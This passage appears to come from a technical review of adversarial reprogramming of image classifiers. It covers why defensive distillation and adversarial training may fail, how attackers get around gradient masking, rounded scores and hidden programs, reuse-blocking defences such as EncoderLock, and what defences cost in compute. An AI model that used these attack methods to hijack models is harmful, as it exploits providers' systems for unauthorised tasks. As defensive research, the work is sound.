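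The outlier class is also untested against reprogramming, and it may not help. A digit inside a garish frame looks nothing like the training data, but the network learned this class from ordinary images that it classified with low confidence. An attacker with the weights would also train the program to raise the probability of real classes, which lowers the probability left for outliers.

### No direct test

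No published experiment seems to have reprogrammed a defensively distilled model. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested only one defence, adversarial training. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reprogrammed a small CIFAR-10 classifier to read MNIST digits, to compare several defences that add randomness to a network. It didn't test a distilled version of the classifier, which would have been easy to include because Papernot and colleagues had distilled a classifier with the same layers.

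Statements that distillation fails against reprogramming are therefore inferences. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, a guide for developers, write that distillation does not eliminate the vulnerability, although it "might increase the compute required". They give no experiment or source for either claim. They also wrongly describe distillation as a kind of adversarial training, though it doesn't train on adversarial examples.

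### Why masking should do little against reprogramming

Suppose a distilled model with two classes gives an image the logits (100, 0). The second class then has a probability of 1/(1 + e¹⁰⁰), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If distillation made the logits 100 times larger, a comparable undistilled model would have logits of (1, 0) and give the second class a probability of 0.27.

An attacker who wants the model to choose the second class has to raise the second logit relative to the first. The table shows the gradient, with respect to the second logit, of three quantities that an attack might optimize.

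| Quantity the attack follows | Undistilled, logits (1, 0) | Distilled, logits (100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second class | 0.20 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Cross-entropy loss for the first class | 0.27 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Cross-entropy loss for the second class | −0.73 | almost exactly −1 |

The cross-entropy loss for a class is the negative logarithm of its probability. The first row applies to an attack meant to directly raise the second class's probability. If the model has classified the image correctly, the second row applies to the fast gradient sign method, which is meant to raise the loss for the correct class. Both attacks stall on the distilled model.

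In the third row, the gradient does not vanish because the logarithm undoes the exponential in softmax. The loss for the second class is about 100, the gap between the two logits, and raising the second logit by 1 lowers the loss by 1.

The same thing happens with any number of classes. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, start from the gradient of cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit:

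∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the target class, the one the attacker or trainer wants, and 0 for every other class. As distillation pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, the gradient for the target class's logit goes to 0 if the prediction matches the target and to −1 if it doesn't.

Reprogramming minimises the loss in the third row, using the original class that stands for the right answer. The model rarely predicts that class at first, so the gradient is strong. The gradient for an image fades only once the model confidently gives the right answer, and by then the program no longer has to change for that image. Masking should therefore do little to hinder a white-box attacker. This is an inference from the formula, and no reprogramming experiment has confirmed it.

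Tests with adversarial examples support the formula. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) distilled networks at a temperature of 50 on three sets of digit and letter images. On two of the sets, the fast gradient sign method usually left images unchanged because the gradients had vanished. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used a version that lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks became as vulnerable as the other networks.

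Katzir and Elovici found the same difference on a network distilled at a temperature of 30 to tell two MNIST digits apart. With two classes, pushing an image out of one class is the same as pushing it into the other. Both one-step attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so with exact arithmetic they would produce identical images. But the attack that pushed images out of their class mostly failed, while the one that pushed them into the other class succeeded, which suggests that rounding caused the difference.

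### What could make this inference wrong

Some attacks that minimise cross-entropy for a chosen class have failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS, an older attack of this kind, stalled. The gradient of −1 is lost if software rounds the class's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. Calculating the loss directly from the logits or dividing the logits by T avoids this. An attacker whose code did neither might see reprogramming fail and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

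They also found that dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they couldn't explain why. This is a reason not to rely too much on the formula, but a single-step attack is a poor guide to reprogramming, which takes tens of thousands of steps. Even on an undistilled MNIST network, the single-step attack reached a randomly chosen class only 42% of the time.

A more serious possibility is that soft labels change what the network learns. An attacker can remove the masking by dividing the logits by T, but the network keeps the weights it learned from soft labels. If those weights were harder for an adversarial program to repurpose, reprogramming could fail even without vanishing gradients. Adversarial training seems to have a similar effect in the newer robust models.

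The slightly larger changes that Carlini and Wagner needed suggest that distillation has some effect of its own, probably a small one. But their results are for small changes to ordinary pictures, so they are weak evidence about a program that fills most of the image.

The same program also has to work for many images. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), an earlier analysis linked the success of reprogramming to how well the input gradients of different images line up. If distillation made these gradients point in more varied directions, a shared program would be harder to learn even though each gradient was strong. Nobody seems to have measured gradient alignment on a distilled network.

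All the distilled networks in these studies were also small, with ten classes or fewer. Most reprogramming experiments use ImageNet networks with 1,000 classes.

### Attackers who can only send queries

A black-box attacker has to estimate gradients from the scores the service returns, so how much distillation slows the attack depends on how precise those scores are.

Suppose a small change to the program changes the logits from (100, 0) to (100, 1). The probability of the second class rises from about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻⁴³. If the service returned both numbers in full, the attacker could take logarithms and see the loss fall from 100 to 99, so the saturated scores would be no obstacle.

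If the service rounds to four decimal places, the attacker sees 0.0000 both times and estimates a gradient of zero. The gap between the logits would have to shrink to about 10 before the rounded score changed. On the undistilled model, the same shift would change the logits from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and raise the rounded probability from 0.2689 to 0.5000.

Even without deliberate rounding, 32-bit arithmetic turns the smaller probability into zero once the gap exceeds roughly 87 to 104, depending on how the processor handles tiny numbers.

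Saturated and rounded scores would therefore probably slow this attacker down, and in the worst case leave them with little more than the top label. Isaac and Reno's suggestion that distillation might increase the compute required is plausible here, because the attacker would need more queries. But the very large logits were measured on ordinary test images, and an unfamiliar picture with a program around it might produce logits that are closer together. The attacker also averages over many images, and those near the boundary between two classes would still give a usable signal.

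No experiment has measured how many more queries it would take to reprogram a distilled model. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* describes itself as the first work to examine a defence against black-box reprogramming, and that defence is a form of query monitoring.

Saturation could also affect attackers who have the weights, if they rely on the trained output layer that worked so well on robust models. If a distilled model returned one score of 1 and 999 zeros, the layer would receive no information beyond the top label. A provider could get the same protection without retraining by returning only the top label.

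A black-box attacker could also avoid estimating gradients by learning the program on an undefended surrogate. Distillation did not stop adversarial examples made this way. Katzir and Elovici explain that if an altered image already fools an ordinary network, distillation tends to make the model more confident in the wrong answer. A program might not transfer as easily, because it has to keep all the classes of the new task separate on a model it wasn't trained on.

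## Why might hardening against one kind of attack not protect against another?

Elsayed and colleagues suggested three likely reasons why reprogramming still worked on their adversarially trained network: the attacker wants the model to perform a new task rather than make a particular mistake, the change to the input can be much larger than in a standard adversarial attack, and the defence may only work on data like the model's training data. They didn't test these reasons separately.

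Later evidence best supports the explanation based on the size of the change to the input. Unfamiliar data is a weaker explanation, because robustness often extends to it. The attacker's different goal matters mainly because the attacker can choose how to interpret the model's outputs.

### A different goal

Zheng and colleagues point out that reprogramming has essentially the same formula as a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a model misclassify many images. In both cases the attacker looks for one pattern that improves the average loss over many inputs, and only the labels differ.

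If a model gives a photograph the same answer under every change of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, an adversarial program within that limit can't alter the answer, whatever the attacker's goal. Such a program is also weaker than an ordinary adversarial example of the same size, because it has to work on many images at once.

But the attacker doesn't always need to change the model's answer. A robust model's scores for a frog still differ from its scores for a truck, and an attacker can learn which scores go with which animal or vehicle. The method in *You Only Reprogram Once* does this on standard models. The formula for adversarial training doesn't penalise outputs that are useful for someone else's task. This would explain why a trained output layer recovered so much accuracy on robust models.

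### Unfamiliar data

The robustness a model gains from adversarial training can carry over to kinds of data it wasn't trained on. In 2025 work on visual prompting, Zhou and colleagues reprogrammed a robust ImageNet network to classify CIFAR-10 images. The resulting classifier resisted attacks far better than one made from a standard network, so the robustness had survived both the new images and the learned pattern.

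*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for the language model. Changes of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 scale cut the score for captioning photographs from 121.3 to 12.9 with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but only from 108.4 to 95.5 with a hardened encoder called AdvXL-G. On a question-answering test, the score fell from 56.3 to 11.7 with CLIP and from 52.0 to 39.9 with AdvXL-G. But these tests used ordinary photographs, which are much closer to an encoder's usual input than a digit inside a garish frame.

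Some other defences depend heavily on their training data. Purification, for example, uses a generative model to clean each image before classification. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), such a model trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse on CIFAR-100, with and without an attack.

Elsayed and colleagues tried the scrambled digits from 2018 only on standard networks, so that result doesn't show how a defence behaves on unfamiliar data. Zheng and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's accuracy on the new task before reprogramming and its accuracy afterwards. The starting accuracy was between 2.5% and 14.3% in all their tests, including those that ended above 90%. This result doesn't show how a defence behaves on unfamiliar data either.

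### A much larger change

An attacker doesn't need a large program to reprogram a standard model. The nearly invisible programs of 2018 changed each value by only a small percentage of the pixel range and still worked, with lower accuracy. To hide the MNIST digit as well, Elsayed and colleagues built each input like this:

P_X = α · tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X_adv = clip( X_ImageNet + P_X, [0, 1] )

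Here shuffle rearranges the pixels of the digit image X̃ and the mask M in one fixed order, and W holds the adjustable values of the program. The factor α keeps both the digit and the program faint. The attacker adds the result to the same ImageNet photograph for every digit and clips the sum to the valid pixel range. The image still looks like the photograph to a person, but the network's output depends on the digit.

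The network in these tests had no defence. A robust model might well stop the hidden version, because the attack then consists of small changes to an ordinary photograph, which adversarial training covers. If the model kept its answer under all such changes, it would return the same class for every digit. But an attacker could still look for a photograph on which the model is less robust, or use the small differences in its scores. Nobody seems to have tried the hidden version on a robust model, although this would be the most direct way to find out how much the size of the change matters.

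An attacker who doesn't need to hide the adversarial program can make it far stronger than the attacks the defence was trained on. Hou and Liu (2026) measured how quickly protection fades as attacks grow in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different perturbation budgets and tested each one against attacks of several sizes. Budgets and attack sizes are both on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives accuracy on the original task.

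| Training budget | No attack | Attack of 1 | Attack of 2 | Attack of 4 | Attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Some protection carried over to larger attacks. The network trained at a budget of 1 kept 20.5% accuracy against an attack eight times as large, while the standard network had 0%. But training at the matching budget would have doubled that accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a network trained at 1 kept 7.2% accuracy against an attack of 8, compared with 36.8% for a network trained at 8.

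Hou and Liu also built a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input and adjusts to it. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the specialised networks at every size. But it was trained only on attacks that change a pixel value by at most 8, and a full-strength adversarial program can change one by about 128.

A provider couldn't fix this just by raising the budget to 128, because with changes that large an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no model could tell them apart. A frame-shaped program leaves the small image in the centre untouched, so a model could in principle learn to ignore everything around that image. But that would ruin the model for ordinary photographs, and an attacker could respond by laying the program over the whole picture.

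### How far a program can lower the loss

Zheng and colleagues offer a simple model of why size matters. They approximate the attacker's average loss L with a straight line:

L(P) ≈ L(0) + P · g

P is the program and g is the average input gradient over the new task's images, counting only the pixels that the program may change. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best program moves every value by ε against the sign of g. The loss then falls by

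ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. The attacker's gain is therefore the budget times the size of the average gradient. For other kinds of budget, the same formula holds with a matching measure of size, called the dual norm. If the budget limits the program's straight-line length, for instance, the gain is ε times the straight-line length of g.

Adversarial training commonly uses a budget of 4/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Reprogramming papers usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so the same budget becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. A full-range program can change a pixel value by 1, about 32 times that budget.

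Now suppose that adversarial training made every input gradient ten times smaller. The factor of ten is made up for the example. If G is the size of the average gradient on the standard model, the first-order gains are:

| Largest allowed change | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 (the training budget) | 0.031 G | 0.0031 G |
| 1 (full range) | G | 0.1 G |

The defence cuts the attacker's gain by 90% for perturbations within the budget used in training. But a full-range program still gains 0.1 G on the robust model, about three times the 0.031 G that a program within the budget gains on an undefended model. Reducing the full-range gain to that level would require gradients 32 times smaller than the undefended model's.

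The gain also depends on whether the images call for similar changes. Zheng and colleagues measure this with an alignment ratio:

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i. If half the images need a pixel to be brighter and half need it to be darker by the same amount, the two effects cancel and that pixel adds nothing to g. The ratio is 1 when no pixel has such a conflict and 0 when everything cancels.

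Gradients at right angles to one another do not always give an r of 1, although Zheng and colleagues write that they do. Their example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), does give an r of 1. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, but they give an r of 0.5 because they have opposite signs at the second pixel.

Making every gradient ten times smaller divides both the top and the bottom of the ratio by ten, so r stays the same. A defence that only shrinks gradients therefore doesn't affect how closely the program gradients from different images align. To make a shared program hard to find, the defence would have to change the gradients' directions.

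### Where the straight line fails

A straight-line approximation is reliable for small changes, and Zheng and colleagues say it may also hold for larger ones if the model's loss curves little. A full-range program is far too large a change for anyone to expect the approximation to hold in a deep network. With a starting loss of 5 and a G of 100, for example, the formula predicts that a full-range program would bring the loss to −95, which is impossible because cross-entropy can't fall below zero.

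A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the model performs the new task. Suppose a network puts all ten digits in one class. A program that evens out the ten probabilities could greatly reduce the average loss, to about 2.3, while accuracy stays at the 10% expected from guessing. This is why a purely linear model can follow the first-order formula quite well and still be useless for reprogramming.

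The worked example suggests that a full-range attacker should have plenty of room, yet frame-shaped programs lost half or more of their accuracy on several tasks when run on the newer robust models. Either robust training changed something other than the size of the gradients, or the straight-line approximation is a poor guide. Measuring r on robust and standard versions of the same network would help to show which, but nobody seems to have done it.

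### What gradient alignment explains

Zheng and colleagues tested their ideas on 14 combinations of network, original task and new task. The networks were AlexNet and EfficientNet, both ImageNet designs, and CWNet, the small digit classifier whose failure had puzzled them. They trained each program on 5,000 images for 100 passes. The table shows eight of the 14 results, with r measured before and after the program was trained.

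| Original task → new task | Network | Reprogramming accuracy | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Chinese digits | EfficientNet | 98.1% | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet → MNIST | AlexNet | 90.1% | 29.0% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 46.0% | 13.6% | 11.3% |
| MNIST → Chinese digits | CWNet | 45.3% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Chinese digits → MNIST | AlexNet | 21.8% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
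| Chinese digits → MNIST | CWNet | 19.1% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| None (untrained) → Chinese digits | AlexNet | 28.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| None (untrained) → MNIST | EfficientNet | 11.8% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

Across all 14 tasks, the final value of r had a correlation of 0.98 with reprogramming accuracy. Reprogramming worked poorly on small networks, untrained networks, and an AlexNet trained only to read ten Chinese digits. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reprogramming works best when a large model has learned a complex task and the new task is simple.

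The starting value of r had no significant correlation with accuracy, mostly because of the two tasks where r started above 92%. Before there is a program, each digit is surrounded by blank space, and the network tends to put nearly all the digits in one or a few classes. Almost every image then needs the same change, away from those classes. The gradients therefore agree, which makes r high, but following them doesn't separate the digits into the correct classes.

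Englert and Lazić call the correlation of 0.98 unsurprising, since Zheng and colleagues measured r after the attack had already succeeded or failed. They also say it is unclear how anyone could use the correlation to predict success.

A rough calculation suggests that a high final r may be partly a result of successful reprogramming. If n images had random, unrelated gradients of similar size, r would be about 1/√n. For the 1,000 test images that Zheng and colleagues used, this is about 3%, close to the values for the worst failures. Once a program works, correctly classified images have gradients near zero, so only the errors contribute much to r. EfficientNet got 19 of the 1,000 Chinese digits wrong. Nineteen unrelated gradients would give an r of about 23%, and the measured value was 21.1%. The match is looser for other tasks, and real gradients aren't random.

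The model also predicts that larger frames help the attacker, because each extra pixel adds to ‖g‖₁. They did, but only modestly. Expanding the area around the MNIST digit from 64 by 64 pixels to 224 by 224 gave the program about 15 times as many pixels and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 90.6% on EfficientNet and from 76.5% to 90.1% on AlexNet. So an attacker gets most of the benefit from a fairly small frame, and a provider would gain little protection by accepting only smaller pictures.

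### Untrained networks

Englert and Lazić's better results with untrained networks depended on batch normalisation layers, which shift and scale the numbers passing through a network using averages recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded averages, so by default these layers do nothing.

Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network, let the layers record their averages, and then froze everything. They also mixed digit and program differently, enlarging the digit to fill the picture and giving it a weight of only 4.6%, with the program making up the rest. Averaged over five random starts, MNIST accuracy was:

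- EfficientNet-B0: 91.8%
- ResNet-50: 91.1%
- ResNet-101V2: 90.9%
- Inception-v3: 90.2%
- ResNet-50V2: 88.8%
- ResNet-152V2: 72.0%

Zheng and colleagues got 11.8% accuracy from an untrained EfficientNet, no better than guessing. The two teams used different versions of the attack, so the normalisation layers may not explain the whole difference.

These results show that a network with no learned features can be reprogrammed to read digits, which makes it less likely that a defence could stop reprogramming for easy tasks just by changing the features a model learns. They are weaker evidence about harder tasks. Englert and Lazić also tested two other sets of small greyscale images, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST, and got broadly similar results, though with lower accuracy in several cases. They left harder tasks to future work.

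Englert and Lazić's proof that training can make reprogramming fail applies only when the attacker fixes the label mapping in advance and the new task's two classes lie the wrong way round for that mapping. It does not cover an attacker who can swap the two labels after studying the model. Englert and Lazić suggest testing whether long training has the same effect in practice, but they report no such experiment.

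### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

Researchers have often tested whether a model trained against one attack resists others. These tests have rarely included reprogramming, but they show which kinds of difference between attacks affect whether protection carries over.

Robustness carries over well when only the attacker's search method changes. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes a defence for vision transformers that adds trained tokens, processed along with the image. The training used only projected gradient descent. Under AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, ImageNet accuracy rose from 1.8% to 60.1% for the large DINOv2-L model and from 0.5% to 29.5% for the smallest version. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification* similarly finds that adversarial training generalises better than purification to different attacks of the same kind and size.

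Protection carries over less well when the attacker's budget is measured differently. Most adversarial training uses the L∞ norm, which caps the change to each value separately, so an attack can alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which allows large changes to a few pixels. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) presents an attack that showed adversarially trained models were not robust under both norms at once. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) gives a theoretical reason. If adversarial examples were spread evenly through a space with very many dimensions, a perfect defence under one norm would have no chance of protecting against attacks under the other. This is an extreme case, because real adversarial examples are not spread evenly.

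Attacks that no simple norm describes are even harder to defend against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) compares 48 ImageNet models trained against eight attacks. Defences trained under the L∞ norm did not generalise to different attacks. L2 training generalised better, and training under both norms added little.

Training against a wider range of attacks can help against new ones. A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), tested CIFAR-10 networks trained under several norms against quite different kinds of attack. These networks withstood all of the attacks almost twice as often as the best of the other networks, and they lost only a little accuracy on unaltered images.

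The same mixed pattern appears outside image recognition. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. Adversarial training cut the average attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.25, but the benefit depended on the type of attack and the examples used in training.

Even the broadest recent tests use images that stay close to the original. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports 7,200 measurements on models trained at 4/255 under the L∞ norm, then tested on other norms and on common faults such as blur, snow and noise. The test budgets were 4/255 under L∞, 2 under L2, and 75 under L1 (the sum of all the changes). On the same pixel scale, a program that moved every value of a 224-by-224 picture from mid-grey to black or white would measure about 194 under L2, nearly 100 times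 the budget, and about 75,000 under L1, 1,000 times the budget. Good results on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence of protection against a full-strength program.

Reprogramming also has a different purpose from these attacks, and researchers who classify attacks by purpose have tended to leave it out. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) organises the field around backdoors planted during training, attacks on a model's weights, and adversarial examples. A defence can do well against all three without having been tested against reprogramming.

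Defenders could add reprogramming to the attacks they train against. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that methods for resisting several attacks usually assume the defender knows them all beforehand, and proposes updating a model as new kinds of attack appear. Reprogramming has been public since 2018, so defenders know the method, but they don't know which task an attacker will choose.

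### Training a model to resist reuse

Some researchers have tried to prevent reuse directly. In non-transferable learning, the owner trains a model to do well on authorised data and badly on prohibited data. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Probe-Me-Not*, give the loss as

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_T · L_dis)

L_S is the loss on authorised data, and L_T is the loss on prohibited data. L_dis measures the distance between the model's internal features for the two kinds of data, and α and β control the strength of the penalty. The owner lowers the total by keeping L_S small while making L_T and L_dis large, up to the limit β.

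Non-transferable learning works if people use the model exactly as supplied, but Ding and colleagues studied attackers who do more. In an attack called probing, someone takes the model's internal features, which some companies sell access to, and trains a new output layer on them. Non-transferable learning can move the features of prohibited images far from those of authorised ones and still leave them grouped by class, so a new layer can easily separate the classes. When Ding and colleagues probed models protected by two methods of this kind, the models often either remained useful for the prohibited task or lost considerable accuracy on the authorised one.

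Their alternative, EncoderLock, includes the attacker in the training. It has three steps, which the owner repeats:

1. Find the weights that matter a lot for the prohibited task and little for the authorised one, by comparing the two loss gradients.
2. Change only those weights, so that the loss rises on the prohibited task and stays low on the authorised one.
3. Train a fresh output layer for the prohibited task, as an attacker would, and use it in the next round.

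Ding and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, with USPS, another set of handwritten digits, as the prohibited task. Probing accuracy on USPS fell from 93.8% to 13.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while MNIST accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In a similar test on a VGG-11 network, making the attacker's output layers wider or deeper never brought accuracy on the prohibited task above 17.9%.

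The owner doesn't need labelled examples of the prohibited task. Ding and colleagues tested three versions of a method for blocking the recognition of military vehicles. One used labelled photographs, one used unlabelled photographs, and one started from a text description and used AI-generated pictures. Probing accuracy fell from 60.6% to 11.5% with labelled photographs, 18.3% with unlabelled photographs and 23.7% with generated pictures. Accuracy on the authorised photographs fell from 96.6% to between 92.9% and 94.2%.

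The lock is weaker when the permitted and prohibited tasks are similar. For a VGG-11 network trained to read house numbers, the version without labels only reduced accuracy on computer-generated digits from 97.0% to 94.0%. As a side effect, blocking military vehicles reduced accuracy on a set of weapon pictures more than on ordinary vehicles or animals.

Nobody seems to have tested either approach against reprogramming. Ding and colleagues mention visual prompting as another way to adapt a model, but they studied only probing. EncoderLock might help, because training an output layer on a model's 1,000 scores is similar to probing, though the scores provide less information than the internal features. But EncoderLock is trained on unmodified prohibited images. An adversarial program would place those images inside a frame or under a strong pattern, and the lock might not hold for inputs that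 look so different.

A direct defence would have to include the program in the training as well. Extending the idea behind EncoderLock gives an objective such as

min over θ of [ L_own(θ) − λ · min over P, h of L_new(θ, P, h) ]

The inner part finds the program P and label mapping h that make the model with weights θ best at the forbidden task. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the loss on that task is high even with the best P and h, while the loss on the model's own task stays low. λ sets the balance between these two goals. Adversarial training has a similar structure, but its inner step only has to find a small change to each image. In this defense, the inner step is a whole reprogramming attack, which the owner would have to repeat or update each time the weights changed.

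The owner would also have to choose which tasks to forbid. That is feasible for a few known dangers, such as recognising military vehicles or solving a particular kind of CAPTCHA, but it wouldn't stop someone who only wants free computation and can pick any task not on the list.

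## How much extra compute do adversarial training and defensive distillation demand?

Adversarial training in its usual form takes roughly six to eleven times as much compute as standard training, and defensive distillation takes about twice as much. Neither makes a network of a given size slower to run. Fine-tuning an existing language model to resist attacks can cost less than $100. These figures are for defenses against adversarial examples, or against prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. No published study seems to report one for defenses against reprogramming.

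### Counting passes through the network

A standard training update takes one forward pass, which produces the outputs and the loss, and one backward pass, which produces the gradients. Adversarial training first runs an attack on the batch. Each of the attack's K steps needs its own forward and backward pass, so one update takes K + 1 pairs of passes instead of one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much compute as standard training, or about 11 times as much for a ten-step attack.

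This estimate is a little high, because an attack step has less to calculate. In a training update, the backward pass works out two gradients at every layer, one for the layer's input and one for its weights. An attack step needs only the input gradients, which carry the loss back to the image. If a forward pass, an input-gradient pass and a weight-gradient pass each count as one unit, a standard update costs 3 units and an attack step costs 2. Relative to standard training, K steps and one update then cost

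(2K + 3) / 3

The table compares both estimates with training times that Shafahi and colleagues report for a mid-sized network. On CIFAR-10, for example, standard training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418.

| Attack steps (K) | K + 1 | (2K + 3)/3 | Measured time, relative to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 (CIFAR-100) |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 (CIFAR-10), 6.4 (CIFAR-100) |
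| 10 | 11 | 7.7 | – |

All three measured ratios fall between the two estimates. Training time also includes work that a count of passes leaves out, such as moving data and updating the images.

The amount of extra compute also depends on the loss. A popular loss called TRADES also compares the network's outputs for the altered and unaltered versions of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that an update using TRADES and a ten-step attack takes 9 times the compute of a standard update. The attack takes 20 units, plus 1 for the outputs on the unaltered image. Computing the loss takes 2 more, and the backward pass takes 4 because it covers both versions. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for a standard update. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not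 All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that TRADES added about 30% to the compute for one pass through the data with a one-step attack, but only 8% with a ten-step attack.

One-step adversarial training takes 2 times as much compute as standard training by the rough count and 1.7 times by the finer one. The robust Inception V3 that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed in 2018 probably took less. Kurakin and colleagues, who trained it, altered only half the images in each batch, so their attack added about 1 unit of compute to the usual 3. That is about a third more in total if they trained for the usual number of updates. The best-known evidence that adversarial training fails against reprogramming therefore comes from one of the forms that take the least compute.

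### Two trainings for distillation

Defensive distillation needs no attacks, but it trains two networks of the same size. With N training images and E passes through the data, standard training costs 3EN units. Distillation costs 3EN for the first network, N for the forward pass that produces the soft labels, and 3EN for the second network. Relative to standard training, that is

(6EN + N) / 3EN = 2 + 1/(3E)

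Papernot and colleagues trained for 50 passes, so they used 2.007 times as much compute as standard training. Papernot and McDaniel's 2017 revision labels each image about 20 times to measure the network's uncertainty. Over 50 passes, this would raise the ratio to about 2.13.

These figures come from the procedure, and nobody seems to have published timings to check them against. Papernot and colleagues call the training overhead low and argue that it matters less than running time because it is fixed. Distillation adds no compute per query.

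A provider would also have to choose a distillation temperature. Papernot and colleagues recommend finding one by experiment and tried nine values from 1 to 100. Both networks train at the chosen temperature, so a search over nine values takes 18 full training runs. Adversarial training needs similar experiments to set the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps, and each trial takes several times as much compute as a standard run.

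### Cheaper methods from 2019 and 2020

Early adversarial training on ImageNet was out of reach for most organisations. Shafahi and colleagues mention two projects that used 53 and 128 graphics processors. Their own "free" method avoids almost all the extra computation by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the weights and the image, then updating both at once. The trainer runs each batch through the network m times in a row so the perturbation can grow, and divides the number of passes through the data by m to keep the total number of training steps the same.

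"Adversarial Training for Free!" describes a method that trains on each minibatch m times in a row. With m set to 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, five minutes more than standard training. The network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a twenty-step attack, compared with 45.8% for a network trained with seven-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, the method took about two days on four graphics processors and reached 40% accuracy under attack.

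Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the one-step attack that most researchers had abandoned. Their version starts from a random perturbation within the budget instead of from the unaltered image, takes one step slightly larger than the budget, and cuts off any excess. With this change and general tricks for faster training, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes. An ImageNet network took 12 hours to reach 43%, against a budget of only 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

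In Wong and colleagues' table, the best one-step network reached 46.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.7% for seven-step training with the same speed-ups, although they call their one-step method as effective as multi-step training. The faster seven-step training took 69 minutes, while the table lists 4,966 minutes for the original 2017 version. Training times from different papers are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a defence needs, because hardware, network design and general training tricks can matter more than the number of attack steps.

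The fast method can also fail without obvious signs. With a step twice the size of the budget, a network kept 86% accuracy on unaltered images but scored 0% under a multi-step attack, a failure Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues described a related problem in 2016. Their one-step attack used the correct label to build each perturbation, and the network learned to exploit the resulting regularities, so it did better on altered images than on unaltered ones.

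Researchers still use these methods. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains all its robust models with the free method, and Li and colleagues' tests of visual prompting include a network from Wong and colleagues.

### What robust image models cost now

More recent robust models are expensive mainly because researchers train larger networks on far more images. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or over 31 hours per network. They then took the best network at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

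accuracy = C · (compute)^0.01

Accuracy under attack scales with compute to the power of 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 63% would take about 130 times the compute, although the exponent is rounded, so the true figure could be quite different. The electricity bill grows much faster, with an exponent of 0.95, so doubling the compute nearly doubles the bill.

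Bartoldson and colleagues found better ways to spend the compute. Their scaling law predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

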